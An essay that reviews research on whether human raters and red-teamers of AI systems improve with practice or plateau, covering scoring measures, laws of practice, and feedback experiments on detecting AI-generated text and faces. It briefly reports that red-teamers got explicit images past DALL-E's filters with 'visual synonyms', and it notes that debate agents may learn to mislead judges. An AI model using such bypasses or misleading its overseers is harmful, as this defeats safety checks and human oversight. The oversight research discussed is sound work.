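# Whether human raters and red-teamers reach a ceiling in accuracy and speed with practice

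## Raters, red-teamers and what a ceiling would mean

People check AI systems in two main ways. Raters judge a system's output by picking the better of two answers, scoring a summary from 1 to 7, or marking a reply as harmful or harmless. Red-teamers write prompts meant to draw out harmful or faulty behavior so that developers can fix it. Both jobs are repetitive, and people usually improve at things they repeat. Developers rely on the judgments of raters and red-teamers at nearly every stage of building a model, so it matters how far they improve and whether the improvement stops at some level.

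In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of outputs, developers train a second model (the reward model) to predict which output a rater would prefer, and the AI system learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. If raters consistently prefer the wrong outputs, the system learns to produce them. Developers also use human labels to fine-tune models, measure quality and calibrate the AI models that now do much of the judging, as Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) describe in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*.

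The same kinds of people help decide whether a model is safe to release. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company engages crowd workers for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, and uses input from outside evaluators in its risk determinations and launch decisions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists expert red-teaming by third parties among the evidence on catastrophic risk. At OpenAI, red-teamers found that "visual synonyms" (descriptions of things that only look like the forbidden thing) could get sexually explicit images past the defenses of the image generator DALL-E, and the company strengthened those defenses before release. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, add that OpenAI turns red-teamers' prompts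 into automated tests, so the tests can omit whatever the red-teamers missed. After release, human reviewers may keep auditing samples of live conversations.

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) discussed debate, a proposed training method in which two AI agents argue for different answers and a human judge picks the winner. The agents learn only to win, so if judges fall for misleading arguments, the agents learn to mislead. For debate to work, they wrote, "we need to know if people are strong enough as judges." They guessed that debate would correct a judge's biases if the judge's ability was above some threshold, and make them worse if it was below. They said this was only an intuition, and that nobody knew which side of the threshold people fall on.

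Irving and Askell's list of open questions begins with how skilled people are as judges by default, and later includes "Can we train people to be better judges?" They suggest practice as one intervention, along with peer review, formal training and tournaments. Their main reason for hope came from forecasting. In Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, some amateurs (the "superforecasters") predicted world events better than their peers and many professionals for years, and improved with careful practice. Brief training in probability also helped ordinary forecasters, even one or two years later. Irving and Askell hoped to find or train "superjudges" in the same way.

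The analogy between raters and forecasters is imperfect because forecasters eventually find out whether the event happened, while raters often never learn whether their judgments were right. Irving and Askell described a related problem for researchers, who can't measure how well a judge did without a source of truth. They proposed starting with questions whose answers the experimenters know but the judge does not.

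### Scoring a rater

Researchers score a rater against a reference label for each item, the answer they treat as correct. Experts, who can be wrong, usually set these labels. The obvious measure is accuracy, the share of a rater's judgments that match the labels. Accuracy can be misleading when faults are rare, because a rater who never reports a fault still scores high.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 outputs, 100 contain a fault. A rater catches 80 of the 100 faults and wrongly flags 135 of the 900 sound outputs. The rater's sensitivity (the share of real faults caught) is 80%, the false-alarm rate (the share of sound outputs wrongly flagged) is 15%, and accuracy is 84.5%. A colleague who passed every output without reading it would catch no faults but have an accuracy of 90%.

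Net detection rate avoids this by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the sensitivity. The first rater gets 0.80 − 0.15 = 0.65 and the colleague gets 0. A perfect rater gets 1, and a negative score means that the rater flags sound outputs more readily than faulty ones. The subtraction also means that a rater cannot gain just by becoming more suspicious, since extra flags on sound outputs cost as much as extra catches earn. Statisticians know the measure as Youden's J, and Luo and Gao (2026), in *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, use it for an audited production record at Meta. They show what a low value does to anyone relying on the labels. If *p* is the true share of faulty outputs, then on average:

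share flagged = false-alarm rate + (net detection rate × *p*)

For the rater above, the flagged share is 0.15 + 0.65 × 0.10, or 21.5%, more than twice the true share of 10%. If the system gets worse and the true share doubles to 20%, the flagged share rises only to 28%, an increase of 6.5 points instead of 10. As long as the error rates hold steady, a rater with a low net detection rate understates every change in the true share.

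Many studies have no reference labels, so they instead report agreement, or how often raters give the same label. Two raters who each pass 90% of outputs at random will agree 82% of the time, so researchers usually correct for chance. The common correction, Cohen's kappa, is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish reanalyzed ratings of AI-written news summaries and found that pairs of raters gave identical scores for factual accuracy 68.5% of the time, but a version of kappa that penalizes large disagreements more heavily was only 0.50 for accuracy and 0.31 for coherence. Most scores were at the top of the 7-point scale, where raters can easily agree without distinguishing much between summaries.

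Raters can agree closely and still be wrong, because they can share a mistake. Luo and Gao give the example of a group of raters who report almost no faults and so agree nearly all the time. When some of them start to notice real faults, agreement can fall while the labels get better. A study that tracked only agreement would record this learning as a decline.

Ratings on a scale also depend on raters' habits, since some raters are harsher than others and some avoid the ends of the scale. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish separate these habits from the quality of the output with the many-facet Rasch model, a statistical model from educational testing. In this model, the log-odds that an output receives one score rather than the score just below equal the output's quality minus the sum of the criterion's difficulty, the rater's severity and a threshold for that step of the scale. The adjustment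 changed the ranking of the summarizing systems, moving two models trained on human feedback ahead of all the others and of the summaries written by people. In a study of practice, drift is a concern because a rater who slowly becomes harsher will produce a trend in the scores that is unrelated to skill.

### Scoring a red-teamer, and measuring speed

The usual measure of a red-teamer is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that count as successes. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found it in 66 of the 76 red-teaming papers they reviewed (*What Counts as Attack Success?*, 2026). Some practitioners also look at coverage, which is how much of the space of possible attacks a red team has explored, and diversity, which is how much its attacks differ from one another. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues heard this mainly from people with a background in reinforcement learning (*Red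 Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, 2026). Nobody can compute a red-teamer's sensitivity, the share of a model's faults that the red-teamer finds, because nobody knows how many faults a model contains.

A red-teamer's measured success rate also depends on how success is judged. Wan and colleagues ran eight common automated evaluators over the same 520 responses that one model, Llama 3, had given to an automated attack. The evaluators' success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, and a human annotator put the rate at 5.0%. The cutoff also changes the result. With one evaluator that scored harm from 1 to 5, the success rate across two models was 4.6% when scores of 3 or higher counted and 1.3% when only 5s did. A change of evaluator could therefore make a red-teamer's success rate triple over a month, so it is worth checking for one before crediting practice.

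Speed is easier to define. For a rater it is the time per item, and for a red-teamer it is the time or number of attempts per fault found. Neither figure means much alone, because a rater can always go faster by reading less, and a red-teamer's time depends heavily on the target. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes expert red-teamers who needed 10 minutes to find an attack that worked across many harmful biology requests on one leading system, and more than 7 hours on another system released six months later. The later system took longer because it required a new attack, whereas a known weakness was enough to break the earlier one.

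A red-teamer who improves every month can still get flat or worsening results if the models improve too. Ahmad and colleagues expect a similar problem with judgment, because people will need more knowledge to assess how risky an output is as models reason better about advanced subjects. Researchers have to keep the model fixed to detect learning, or at least compare people who faced the same one.

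### Why a learning curve goes flat

A learning curve plots performance against the amount of practice. A plateau is a stretch of the curve where performance stops improving, and researchers can observe it directly. Calling it a ceiling is a stronger claim, because it means that more practice of the same kind could not improve performance further. If the data end on a plateau, researchers cannot tell from them whether performance has reached a ceiling or would improve again with more practice. They can estimate a limit by fitting a formula to the curve, but the estimate depends partly on which formula they choose.

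A ceiling reached with one kind of practice may not hold with another. A rater who labels thousands of items without ever hearing which labels were wrong might reach a ceiling that a week of instruction would lift. If people level off below Irving and Askell's threshold through repetition alone, developers can still try feedback, training or teams. If nothing gets people above it for some type of question, Irving and Askell advise giving up on that type and keeping AI systems from pretending to answer it.

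If a rater's accuracy has been flat for a month, the rater may have learned everything that repetition can teach. The remaining errors might come from missing knowledge, which labeling more items does not provide. During their own labeling, Wan and colleagues noticed that an annotator who can program can tell whether a piece of code would work, but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country as plausible. Researchers can test whether missing knowledge explains the plateau by adding feedback or instruction and checking whether accuracy starts to improve again.

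A ceiling may also come from errors in the reference labels. If 10% of the labels are wrong on a set of yes-or-no questions, a perfect rater scores only 90%. The errors also make improvement look smaller than it is. When a rater's true accuracy rises from 90% to 95%, and the rater's errors are unrelated to those in the labels, the measured score rises only from 82% to 86%. Expert review of disputed items can fix the labels, but only where a right answer exists. When asked for a fake news story, Llama 3 wrote an absurd one about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Two of the evaluators that Wan and colleagues tested flagged it for violence, and two others treated it as parody. Practice cannot bring a rater closer to an answer that nobody agrees on. Irving and Askell expect some disagreements about good and bad to persist even among people with full knowledge and unlimited time to think.

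A test can also be too easy to show further improvement. If raters already get 98 of 100 items right, they can gain only two points, and random variation will hide a gain that small. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish could not say whether the summary ratings piled up at 7 because the summaries were that good or because the raters could not tell the top scores apart. In Meta's record, the human labels eventually stopped disagreeing with the audit at all. Luo and Gao take this to mean that human performance could no longer be measured, not that it was perfect. Harder items would fix this, but their correct answers tend to be the hardest to establish. Irving and Askell ran into this problem when they listed what a good experiment would need, because they wanted questions with known answers and also wrong answers plausible enough to fool someone.

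Lastly, effort may have dropped. Large testing companies employ many career raters and train them heavily, whereas AI developers often hire crowd workers or bring in experts for short projects. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish list attention and motivation among the things that make human labels vary. A rater could know more in the third month than in the first but care less, leaving accuracy unchanged. The strain can be worse for red-teamers, who spend their days thinking like attackers and reading harmful material. Ahmad and colleagues warn that this can lower productivity and cause psychological harm. One way to check whether effort has dropped is to pay a bonus for accuracy. If accuracy jumps immediately, the raters already had the skill.

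A rising curve can also mislead, because a group's average accuracy can rise without any rater improving. Suppose five raters have an accuracy of 70% and five have 90%, so the group averages 80%. If three of the weaker raters quit or lose their contracts, the average rises to about 84%. This is a realistic worry, because removing weak raters is normal quality control. Irving and Askell recommend it, provided the filter does not introduce too much bias, and Meta's regular tests led to more than 70 reassignments of reviewers during the period when Luo and Gao report improvement. Conversely, if a company promotes its best raters to review the others' work, the average of the remaining raters may stay flat even though each of them improves. Researchers can avoid most of these problems by following the same individuals throughout and reporting separately on the people who left.

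## What theories of practice predict

Psychologists have drawn learning curves since the 1890s, usually by timing people as they repeat a simple task. This work has produced two formulas. In both, people speed up quickly at first, then more slowly as they approach a limit. The formulas differ in how soon people get near that limit, so they make different predictions about whether a rater who has labeled a few thousand items can still get much faster.

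### Two laws of practice

The older formula is the power law of practice. It gives the average time T that a person needs on attempt number n:

T(n) = A + B × n^(−a)

A is the floor, the time that would remain after unlimited practice. B is how far above the floor the person starts, and a sets how quickly the gap closes. For example, a rater with A = 5 seconds, B = 15 seconds and a = 0.4 would need 20 seconds for the first item, about 11 for the tenth, 7.4 for the hundredth and 5.9 for the thousandth. Time per item falls by about 9 seconds between the first and tenth items, but by only about 1.4 seconds between the hundredth and the thousandth.

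E. R. F. W. Crossman promoted the power law in 1959, drawing partly on data about how fast people rolled cigars (Rosenbaum and Janczyk, 2019, *Who is or was E. R. F. W. Crossman*). In 1981 Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom compared formulas on 15 experiments that ranged from motor skills to problem solving, and the power law fitted better than its main rival in all 15.

Rosenbloom and Newell (1982), in *Learning by Chunking*, proposed that progress slows with practice because most of the patterns left to learn are rare. People learn to recognize patterns ("chunks"), and they handle a chunk faster than they handle its parts one at a time. In the task they modeled, a person sees a row of ten lights, some of them on, and presses the matching buttons. A beginner responds to single lights, and with practice learns pairs and then larger groups. Small patterns come up often, so people learn them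 early, but any particular arrangement of all ten lights comes up only about once in 1,023 trials. In an earlier experiment with this task, performance followed a power law over more than 75,000 trials, and Rosenbloom and Newell's simulation produced a curve of the same kind. However, they had to assume that the model learned a chunk on only 1% of its opportunities. Otherwise it would have learned the whole task within about four passes through the patterns.

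If raters learn in the same way, they should soon recognize at a glance a common fault, such as swapped names in a summary. Even after thousands of items, they would still have to work through an unusual fault step by step.

The rival formula is the exponential law:

T(n) = A + B × e^(−rn)

Here each attempt closes the same share of whatever gap remains. With r = 0.02, the share is about 2%. The two laws can start at nearly the same place and end at the same floor but take very different routes:

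| Item number | Power law (a = 0.4) | Exponential law (r = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 s | 19.7 s |
| 10 | 11.0 s | 17.3 s |
| 100 | 7.4 s | 7.0 s |
| 1,000 | 5.9 s | 5.0 s |
| 10,000 | 5.4 s | 5.0 s |

Under the exponential law, the rater halves the remaining gap every 35 items and has almost nothing left to gain by the thousandth. Under the power law, the rater has to multiply the total number of items by about 5.7 to halve the gap. After 1,000 items, that means rating roughly 4,700 more to save half a second per item. The rater's weekly times would probably look flat even though the rater was still improving.

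### What averaging does to the curve

Newell and Rosenbloom had averaged each experiment's data over the participants, which can make exponential learning look like a power law. Suppose two raters both improve exponentially from the same start to the same floor, one closing about 10% of the remaining gap per item and the other about 1%. At first their average gap shrinks by 5.5% per item. By the fiftieth item the fast learner has almost reached the floor, so nearly all of the remaining gap belongs to the slow learner and the average shrinks by only 1.1% per item. A rate of improvement that falls in this way is typical of a power law.

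Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort (2000) therefore fitted curves to each person separately, using 17 data sets, and found that the exponential law fit most people better. *Refining the Law of Practice* (Evans, Brown and colleagues, 2018) reanalysed the same data sets with a method that accounts for each formula's flexibility, because a more flexible formula could fit any data better. An exponential form still fit best in 15 of the 17, and the two exceptions were both mental arithmetic. Adding a delay to the formulas, so that a person could improve slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, improved the fit in 13 of the 17.

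The evidence for individuals now favors the exponential law, at least on tasks like visual search, counting and arithmetic, which usually take seconds. A rater who checks a long AI-written report for errors, however, may be learning several things at different speeds. Evans and colleagues think such mixed learning could be why arithmetic was the exception. Still, a smooth, seemingly endless improvement in a company's average labeling times doesn't show that any of its raters are improving that way.

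### Why early data say little about the floor

The parameter A, the floor on predicted time, matters most for a ceiling on speed and is the hardest to estimate. Anderson (1999) reports Heathcote and Mewhort's complaint that most attempts to fit power functions had ignored it. Rosenbloom and Newell's short statement of the law also omits it. Without A, the predicted time keeps falling toward zero, so the formula rules out a floor by assumption.

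Including A helps only if people have practiced enough. A second rater with a floor of 3 seconds (B = 14.5 and a = 0.26) would be hard to distinguish from the rater above, whose floor is 5 seconds. Between the tenth item and the hundredth, their predicted times differ by at most 0.15 seconds, and real times on single items vary by far more than that. The predictions differ by 2.5 seconds on the first item, but that is a single noisy measurement, and the rater may have spent that time finding the right button. Even at the thousandth item, the gap is only half a second.

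The choice of formula can make an even larger difference. Evans and colleagues fitted both an exponential and a power law to one person's times for typing a complex sequence of keys. The exponential fit predicted that the person's typical time would eventually reach 1.71 seconds, while the power-law fit predicted 0.11 seconds, which nobody could achieve. So a forecast of raters' eventual speed based on their first week of work mostly reflects the formula the forecaster picked.

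### Plateaus that people get past

Both laws assume that a person keeps using roughly the same method. When people change method, they can leave a plateau that looked final.

The classic case is William Lowe Bryan and Noble Harter's *Studies in the Physiology and Psychology of the Telegraphic Language* (1897), for which Harter questioned 37 working telegraph operators, including seven recognized experts and eight barely skilled enough to keep their jobs. According to Jovanovic (1995), operators in the study were four or five times as productive after ten months. But some of the learning curves seemed to flatten for a while and then rise again. In *Studies on the Telegraphic Language* (1899), Bryan and Harter described the skill as a hierarchy of habits. The usual reading is that operators took down messages letter by letter until they could go no faster, and improved again once they learned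 to listen for larger patterns.

There is little evidence for this appealing explanation. Charles Watson (2002), who gave it in a post to a hearing research mailing list, added that the plateaus are statistically "more in the eye of the beholder." Evans and colleagues also point out that such plateaus tend to disappear when experimenters let people rest and teach them the best strategy from the start.

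Larger and more recent data support the general idea better than the telegraph data do. Donner and Hardy (2015, *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*) analyzed 25,280 learning curves from users of the brain-training site Lumosity, each with 500 scores on one of four short games. A single power law fitted the averaged scores almost perfectly, but a sequence of separate power laws fitted individuals' scores better. At the transition from one power law to the next, a person's score typically dropped briefly and then rose above its earlier level. Older users had fewer transitions. Donner and Hardy interpret the transitions as changes of strategy.

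They did not observe anyone's strategy, though, and in simulations their method wrongly split about 18% of the curves that had only one piece. Their users were also unusually persistent, having chosen to play the same game at least 500 times. A stronger hint comes from a 2004 experiment by Timothy Rickard that Evans and colleagues reanalyzed. People checked equations such as F + 9 = O by counting through the alphabet until they could remember the answers. In 71% of the practice series, the switch to faster answers was sharp. In about half of all the series, people also sometimes went back to slow answers after finding the faster way.

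In two classic studies of individuals, Gray and Lindstedt (2017), in *Plateaus, Dips, and Leaps*, found plateaus and dips that led to sudden gains. They argue that researchers should look there for people inventing new methods. Destefano and Gray found that the average curve for nine game players matched the progress of none of them. However, dips don't always come from experimenting. *Non-random Deviations from the Power Law of Practice* (2009) traced one slump during long practice at a simple assembly task to a mismatch between the person's skill and the surroundings in which they used it.

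Something similar could easily happen to a rater. Suppose a rater who reads every answer from top to bottom can't get any faster that way, and tries opening the cited source first and checking the answer against it. This takes longer for a few days, so a manager who watches only items per hour might tell the rater to stop, and the plateau would then last. Or the rater might be held up by a slow labeling tool, in which case a better tool will help but more practice won't. A manager could tell these cases apart by asking what the rater was doing differently when the times changed.

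### Speed and accuracy can move separately

Evans and colleagues used only the times of correct answers, so their law describes the speed of correct answers but not the error rate. This omission matters little for simple laboratory tasks, because people can soon do them almost perfectly and, as Rosenbloom and Newell note, keep getting faster long afterward. Raters are often far from perfect, and for oversight their mistakes matter more than their speed.

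A rater can work faster by making more mistakes. Suppose a rater labels 60 items an hour at 90% accuracy in the first week, and 100 items an hour at 80% in the tenth. Correct labels have risen from 54 to 80 an hour, and wrong labels from 6 to 20. These figures alone cannot show whether the rater learned anything. A fair test would be to have the rater label 60 items an hour again. If accuracy returns to 90%, the rater has only changed pace. If it reaches 95%, the rater has become more skilled and has been using that skill to work faster.

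Raters can also make a different trade, between missing faults and raising false alarms. Signal detection theory, which psychologists took over from work on radar, separates this trade from skill. The theory treats each output as producing an impression in the rater's mind of how faulty it is. Faulty outputs produce stronger impressions on average, but the two kinds overlap. The rater flags any output whose impression exceeds some threshold. The rater's ability to tell the two kinds apart is d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the average impressions from faulty and sound outputs, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is where the rater puts the threshold. It is 0 at the midpoint between the two averages, positive for a rater who is reluctant to flag and negative for one who flags readily. If the impressions follow normal curves with equal spread, then

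d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(sensitivity) + z(false-alarm rate)]

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. For example, z is 0 for 50% and 0.84 for 80%.

The rater from the earlier example, with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 15%, has d′ = 0.84 − (−1.04) = 1.88 and c = 0.10. Suppose a supervisor complains about missed faults, and the rater lowers the threshold to c = −0.5 without getting better at telling good outputs from bad, so d′ stays the same. Sensitivity rises to 92% and the false-alarm rate to 33%. On 1,000 outputs with 100 faults, the rater now catches 92 faults instead of 80, but overall accuracy falls from 84.5% to 69.5%. A study would report an improvement if it counted only the faults caught, and a serious decline if it measured only accuracy.

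Such shifts change net detection rate less than they change either measure, but in this example it still falls from 0.65 to 0.59. It can also rise without any gain in d′. A very lenient rater with the same d′ of 1.88 and a criterion of 1 catches about 48% of faults and wrongly flags 3% of sound outputs, for a net detection rate of 0.45. Moving the threshold to the midpoint raises it to 0.65, and clear instructions might achieve that in an afternoon. But 0.65 is the most this rater can reach without getting better at telling faulty outputs from sound ones. A quick early rise followed by a plateau may therefore mean only that the rater has settled on a sensible threshold.

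### When experience produces good judgment

Whether people learn to tell good from bad depends heavily on the cues and feedback they get as they work. The best-known account is *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein. Kahneman had long documented errors in expert judgment, while Klein had studied people such as fire commanders who make good decisions in seconds, but they agreed on two conditions for expertise. The situation must contain regular cues that go with the outcome, and people must be able to learn those cues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. They also warned that confidence is a poor guide, because people who have learned cues that don't work can feel as sure as people who have learned ones that do.

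In *Educating Intuition* (2001), Robin Hogarth called environments kind when feedback is accurate and prompt, and wicked when it is missing or misleading. Hogarth illustrates a wicked environment with an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to spot patients about to develop typhoid. The physician examined patients' tongues by hand, without washing between patients, and so spread the disease. Each new case looked like another correct diagnosis, so more experience would only have made the physician more confident.

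Rating AI outputs sometimes meets the condition about cues. Code that won't run and a quotation missing from the cited article both leave signs that a rater can learn to look for. An invented fact in a fluent paragraph may leave no sign, so the rater has to look it up. Cues can also become less useful when the model changes. A rater may learn that clumsy wording often goes with mistakes, and then receive outputs from a newer model that makes its mistakes in fluent prose. Kahneman and Klein noted that professionals are often expert in some parts of their job and not in others, and there is no reason for raters to be an exception.

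The condition about feedback is a bigger problem, because many raters get none. Others hear only whether they matched their colleagues, which can be worse than no feedback. In a group that passes nearly everything, a rater who starts to notice real faults learns to stop noticing them. The physician learned the wrong lesson in much the same way. Ericsson (2006) distinguishes experience from deliberate practice, meaning exercises designed to improve performance, and attributes experts' better performance to deliberate practice. Paid labeling mostly provides experience. Experimenters can supply the missing feedback by mixing in items with known answers.

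Red-teamers get feedback more easily. The model replies to a prompt within seconds, and they can often see at once whether it refused. They can then change one thing and try again, many times in an afternoon. This is close to a kind environment for learning how to get a particular model to misbehave in a particular way.

Feedback is less reliable for other parts of a red-teamer's job. A red-teamer who gets a model to write out a dangerous procedure may not have the expertise to know whether it would work, so an apparent success may be harmless nonsense. If an automated evaluator scores the attempts, the feedback is quick but may be wrong, and the red-teamer will learn whatever scores well. The model's replies also can't reveal faults that red-teamers never thought to look for. Red-teamers could become very good at one family of attacks while missing the model's other weaknesses, and a rising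 success rate would give them no reason to suspect this.

### Predictions that the data can check

The laws of practice predict that raters' time per item will fall steeply at first and then flatten, and annotation logs can show whether it does. If the exponential law holds for individuals, each rater's times should eventually become nearly constant. If the power law holds, each doubling of experience should still save a little time, even after thousands of items. Researchers would have to fit each rater's curve separately to find out which law holds. Some raters should also slow down for a while and then suddenly speed up, which an average over many raters would hide.

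The prediction for accuracy depends on feedback. Raters who never learn which labels were wrong should get faster while their d′ stays about the same. Their criterion may shift in either direction, so their flag rates could change a good deal without any change in skill. Raters who get prompt, correct feedback should also improve in d′, at least on faults that leave recognizable cues. If d′ rises steadily without feedback, this account is incomplete, and raters may be learning from looking facts up or from seeing hundreds of outputs side by side.

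Chunking theory also predicts that raters will gain most on the kinds of items they see often, and will lose some speed when the subject or the type of fault changes. If an experienced rater moves from news summaries to medical advice and stays just as fast, it is worth checking whether the rater is still reading properly.

Red-teamers should improve quickly against a model that stays fixed, since they can see most of their results. A new model should set them back, and by more if it requires a new kind of attack. Their success rate should also rise faster than their coverage, because they learn from the model's replies only about the attacks they try.

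## Experiments that train raters or give them feedback

Experimenters can test whether training or feedback makes people better judges by giving it to some people and withholding it from others. They need tasks with known answers, so many have used a task similar to rating, in which people decide whether a piece of text or a picture was made by a person or by an AI system. The experimenters know the answers because they generate the fakes themselves. The results are only indirect evidence about rating, because someone who can spot an AI-written paragraph may still miss a false claim in it.

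### Telling AI text from human text

Early attempts at brief training achieved little. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) first asked 780 untrained crowd workers to read five passages each and judge whether a person or a machine wrote each one. The workers were right 58% of the time when the machine was GPT-2 and 50% of the time, the same as guessing, when it was the newer GPT-3.

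Clark and colleagues then tried three short lessons on 1,170 new workers, with all the machine passages written by GPT-3. Some workers read instructions about which features to look for (repetition and false statements) and which to ignore (grammar, spelling and style). Others judged three practice passages and saw the correct answer and a short explanation after each. The rest did the same practice with a human and a machine passage side by side. Accuracy was 52% after the instructions, 55% after the single passages and 53% after the pairs. Only practice with single passages made a statistically significant difference, and that difference was not significant for stories, news or recipes separately.

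The small gain probably reflects more than a greater readiness to call texts machine-written. Clark and colleagues' figures imply that workers who did the practice passages caught about 50% of the machine texts, up from 36%, while their false-alarm rate rose only from about 35% to 39%, so their net detection rate went from about 0 to about 0.1. They had also started to use better cues, since the share of their reasons that concerned a text's content rose from 25% to 50%. But their confidence grew more than their accuracy, which rose by five points. They marked about 65% of their answers as definite, compared with 50% among untrained workers.

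Three passages are very little practice. In *Real or Fake Text?*, Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) gave each person much more by turning the task into a game. Players read a passage one sentence at a time and tried to stop where a language model had taken over from the human writer. They earned five points for the exact sentence and fewer for stopping late, and after each round the game showed whether the human or the model had written each sentence. The players were students in two sections of a university course on AI. Students in one section got fixed extra credit for playing for half an hour. Those in the other got credit in proportion to their points, along with a detailed guide to the mistakes that language models make.

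Players in the section with the guide and points-based credit improved as they played more rounds (a correlation of 0.42 between rounds and score), while those in the other section did not (−0.06). Both sections saw the right answer after every round, so feedback alone was apparently not enough to improve scores. Students with nothing to gain from a high score may have ignored the feedback.

It is hard to say whether the guide or the credit made the difference, because the same students got both. In an exit survey, the best predictor of a player's score was whether the player reported having read the guide, but keen students are also more likely to read guides. The experimenters did not assign individuals at random. If some students stopped early, the scores in late rounds also came from a different mix of people than those in early rounds. Players also got faster over time, although they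 tended to score higher on rounds they took more slowly.

Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) ran the clearest test of feedback in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*. They showed 254 native Czech speakers 17 pairs of short texts, each with one text by a human and one by GPT-4o, and asked which was human. A random half learned the right answer after each pair, while the rest learned their results only at the end. Nobody got a guide or an explanation, so the feedback group had to work out the cues themselves.

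The feedback group was right 65.1% of the time (d′ ≈ 0.55) and the other group 55.4% (d′ ≈ 0.19). Every pair contained exactly one AI text, so people could not raise their score just by becoming more suspicious.

Accuracy also rose from trial to trial, but only with feedback. In Milička and colleagues' statistical model, each further pair multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.05. Centred on the group's average, this is a rise from about 55% on the first pair to about 74% on the last. The estimate is rough because average accuracy varied widely between trials. The model also assumes a steady rise in the log-odds, so it could not have detected a plateau even if people had reached one by the twelfth pair.

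Uncorrected wrong beliefs seem to have held back the people who got no feedback. Participants found the AI text easier to read in about 70% of pairs, and they tended to assume that the more readable text was the human one. Feedback weakened this tendency but did not remove it. Several people in the group without feedback were wrong so consistently that they must have been following a bad rule, and the group did worse than chance on the answers it was most confident about. The feedback group was no more confident on average, but its most confident answers were usually right. How often people used AI made no difference in this experiment, although frequent users have been very good detectors in another.

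The calibration result matters for raters because a company may use their stated confidence to decide which labels to double-check. If its raters were like those who got no feedback, the company would skip some of the worst labels.

### Why feedback can make people worse

Feedback can make performance worse, although Milička and colleagues' result might suggest that any feedback is better than none. *The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance*, a 1996 meta-analysis by Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi, combined 607 comparisons from earlier experiments on many kinds of tasks. On average, feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person to about the 66th percentile of people without feedback. But in more than a third of the comparisons, people who got feedback did worse. Kluger and DeNisi concluded that neither chance variation nor the difference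 between positive and negative feedback could explain this.

Their explanation is that feedback changes what people pay attention to. People usually focus on the task, and feedback that shows how their answer went wrong directs their attention to its details, where they can learn something. Seeing that they have fallen short of a goal may also make them try harder, which helps if they weren't trying hard enough. But feedback can also make people think about how they look to others or whether they are any good at the job. That leaves less attention for the work, and some people give up. In line with this, feedback worked better when it included the correct solution, and worse when it contained praise or threatened people's self-esteem.

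Suppose a rater approves a summary that swaps two companies' revenues. A reviewer could point out the swapped figures, or could tell the rater that they ranked 40th out of 52 for accuracy this week. Only the first kind of feedback shows the rater what to check next time. On Kluger and DeNisi's account, the ranking could even do harm by making the rater worry about losing the contract. Milička and colleagues gave the more useful kind of feedback by showing participants both texts again with the correct labels.

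The meta-analysis predates modern AI, and few of its tasks resembled judging long outputs from a language model. It still gives reason to think that two companies could introduce feedback for raters and get opposite results.

### Training people to spot AI-generated faces

Recent experiments with faces separate skill at spotting fakes from a general suspicion that faces are fake, and they do this better than most of the work on text. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, tested people of typical ability and "super-recognizers", who are exceptionally good at recognizing faces. The training took about five minutes. People saw fake faces with visible flaws, such as a single tooth in the middle of the mouth or hair that met the face oddly, then judged ten faces with feedback and looked at the flawed examples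 again.

| Group | Fakes caught | d′ | Time per face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical ability, untrained | 31% | −0.49 | 1.6 s |
| Typical ability, trained | 51% | −0.07 | 3.0 s |
| Super-recognizers, untrained | 41% | 0.02 | 2.2 s |
| Super-recognizers, trained | 64% | 0.74 | 4.3 s |

Training increased the share of fakes caught in both groups, but only the trained super-recognizers did better than chance at telling fake faces from real ones. Without training, people of typical ability had a negative d′, meaning that they called real faces fake more often than they called fake faces fake. Training raised their d′ to about zero, which is equivalent to guessing.

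Both groups also lost their tendency to call faces real. This change of criterion accounts for part of the rise in fakes caught, but d′ also rose, by similar amounts in the two groups. Gray and colleagues then showed new participants a real and a fake face side by side, so that a greater readiness to call faces fake could not improve accuracy. Among people of typical ability, accuracy was 48% with training and 42% without. Among super-recognizers, it was 64% with training and 54% without.

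The trained people took almost twice as long per face in the first experiment, so they may have been more accurate partly because they looked longer. Looking longer wasn't enough without training, since slower untrained people did no better than faster ones. Trained people of typical ability did somewhat better when they were slower, perhaps because they knew what to look for. Gray and colleagues recruited the trained and untrained people as separate samples, so differences between the samples could also explain some of the gap.

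Rehman, Meier and colleagues (2025), in *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning 184 people to either a training session or a short break. Everyone judged 16 faces beforehand and 16 more afterwards. The training taught people to check a face region by region, starting with the ears and eyes, and to look for flaws such as unnaturally smooth skin and mismatched earrings.

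Afterward the trained group was only 2.79 percentage points more accurate than the control group, or less than half a face out of 16. It caught more fakes but also mistook more real faces for fakes. Rehman and colleagues describe the benefit as moderate, which seems to overstate it.

Earlier results with faces vary as much. Gray and colleagues recount an experiment by Nightingale and Farid in which a short lesson plus feedback on every trial raised accuracy by about 10 points. In another, by Bray and colleagues, people who got advice about flaws did not do significantly better than people who got none. The two experiments differed in more than the use of feedback, so feedback may not be the reason the first was more successful.

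### Clear rules and extra pay

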